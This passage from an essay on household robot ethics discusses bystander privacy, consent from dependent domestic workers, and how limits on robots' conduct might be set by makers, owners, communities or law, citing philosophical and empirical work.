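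The floor could therefore leave the order of serving to each household and rule out acts that degrade people or deny them food, help or safety. People will still dispute the boundary. A woman who eats last by custom may cherish the custom or resent it, and the robot can't tell which from her silence. The robot may also learn to favour some people over others without anyone asking it to. If men correct it freely and women rarely do, its behaviour will gradually fit the men's preferences. A manufacturer would have to compare how well the robot serves each member of a household to detect this.

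A user may want the robot to record visitors, a nanny or people in the street. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) distinguishes visitors, people who live in the home without controlling its devices, and uninvolved people such as neighbours and passers-by. All of them may be unaware of what a device records. Limits on filming can restrict what the robot stores, whom it identifies and where it sends the pictures, but they can't forbid it to see people, because it needs cameras to avoid bumping into them.

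Consent is a weak safeguard when one person depends on another. For *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026) held 30 interviews about smart homes in Jordan in 2022 and 28 more in 2025, after the country passed a data protection law. They spoke to householders, domestic workers, regulators, labour-law experts and activists. Under Jordan's sponsorship system, migrant domestic workers can't change employers or leave the country without their employer's written approval. One worker said of a camera, "Nobody asked me." Another said, "I cannot say anything." If a robot had asked these workers for permission in front of their employers, a yes would have been little evidence that they were willing.

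Parents have a good reason to check that a baby is safe with a nanny. A robot could do this by watching the cot and telling the nanny it is watching, without following her around all day.

### Where the limits could come from

Some people would set the same limits everywhere, since a secret recording can harm someone in any culture. Kazeev and Phan (2026) defend such limits for AI in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They propose that AI systems aim for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to local values only within those limits. They argue that people's preferences, even sincere and widely shared ones, often produce corruption and other failures that those same people want to escape.

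The strongest objection to universal limits is that the people who write them may mistake their own customs for universal truths. Kazeev and Phan reply that their standards can be checked against something other than approval, such as whether forecasts come true or officials apply rules consistently. Such checks work better for accuracy than for hard cases at home. Lawfulness in particular gives little protection where the law permits the harm, and Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem. A minimum set of limits for household robots would need some direct protection for people's bodies, privacy and equal standing. Keeping the set short would reduce the risk of imposing one culture's manners on others.

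Others would defer to communities, whose members know what their customs mean and have to live with the results. Outsiders have often misjudged customs they didn't understand. But members of a community disagree, and the people who speak for it are seldom the adult daughter or the cleaner. A defender can reply that we owe deference only to communities whose members can object safely or leave. But the option to leave is nearly worthless to a daughter who would lose her whole family by taking it. Such conditions also act as a floor, since a community must meet them before others defer to it.

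A third approach is to look for limits that everyone affected could accept. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles for their own reasons. For example, a Catholic might oppose secret filming because of human dignity, a Buddhist out of compassion and an atheist for the sake of personal freedom. Iason Gabriel applied the idea to AI in 2020 and suggested that there might be such a consensus worldwide on human rights.

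A father who believes that religion commands him to watch over his daughter may not join the consensus. If his refusal counts, the limit fails. If Rawlsians call him unreasonable and ignore him, the consensus no longer includes everyone. They can answer that the test of reasonableness is reciprocity. The father would object if his relatives tracked him because of their beliefs, so he is claiming a power over others that he wouldn't grant them over himself. He may reply that fathers and daughters have different roles, but then the dispute is about equality, which the consensus was supposed to supply.

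Contractualists ask which rules people could justify to one another. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards negotiated among all the relevant stakeholders, instead of simply matching preferences. Kazeev and Phan object that if the negotiators hold bad values, the standards they agree on may reflect those values. The best reply comes from T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, under which a rule fails if anyone could reasonably reject it. The daughter could reject secret monitoring even if she would agree to it under pressure. This test protects her better than an actual negotiation would, but somebody has to judge which objections are reasonable.

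Joel Leibo and colleagues doubted in 2025 that people would ever agree on one ethics, even under ideal conditions. They would treat disagreement as normal and manage it with rules that fit each setting and community, several overlapping authorities, and constant revision. But an arrangement can keep the peace because the people at the bottom are too weak to challenge it, as caste hierarchies did for centuries. Overlapping authorities partly address this, since someone whose family and village council ignore her can still go to a court, but they help only if at least one authority will listen and has the power to act.

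### Who decides, and who can object

These arguments leave open who would write the limits into a robot. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that this is a question of governance that engineering alone can't settle. In LaCroix's view, it makes little sense to call a system aligned without saying for whom and what is given up. LaCroix also argues that the people a system affects need ways to contest decisions about it. The people most affected often have the least power to correct the system.

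Makers can put the same limit into every robot and test it before sale. But they also want to please the customer, who is usually the owner rather than the cleaner. In July 2026, two Chinese industry bodies issued an initiative on ethical boundaries for humanoid companion robots, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). The initiative followed UBTech's launch of a lifelike series. UBTech had taken more than 13,000 advance orders and stressed that its robots were "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". Promises like these are easier to check if makers publish their limits, let outsiders test the robots and pay for the harm when a limit fails.

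Owners know their homes best, but other people may need protection from them. Manufacturers still tend to leave it to owners to protect bystanders. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), a review of English-language privacy policies from major brands, found that when policies mention bystanders, they usually do so in obscure disclaimers that make the owner responsible. The policies gave owners almost no practical help with this. A reasonable division of responsibility would let owners add limits but never remove any, and would let everyone in the home read a record of the settings.

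A community could set limits through an assembly. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative group when it is impossible to ask everyone affected, and having others speak for small children. If a minority makes up 5% of the community, a randomly chosen panel of 12 has a 54% chance of including none of its members. Reserved seats would guarantee the minority a place, but one or two members can still lose every vote. The minority would also need the right to appeal to somebody outside the community, at least when a rule affects their safety or equal standing.

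Laws bind makers, owners and communities, and courts can enforce them against people who never agreed to them. But enforcement is hard in private homes. In 2022, householders in Jordan mostly said their cameras were for safety, but by 2025 they often pointed out that the new law didn't forbid cameras. "There's a law, but no one checks," one labour-law expert said. Inspectors can't realistically visit every home, and regular visits would invade people's privacy. They could, however, buy a robot, order it to film a cleaner secretly and see what it does.

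People need a way to complain that bypasses the household, because a daughter can't safely use a complaints page that her parents can read. The robot shouldn't report families on its own initiative, since that would make it an informer in every home, but it could let anyone it serves or records contact an outside body privately. Even this wouldn't protect a worker who risks losing her job and her right to stay in the country if she complains. Any limit meant to protect her has to apply from the first day, without anyone having to ask for it.
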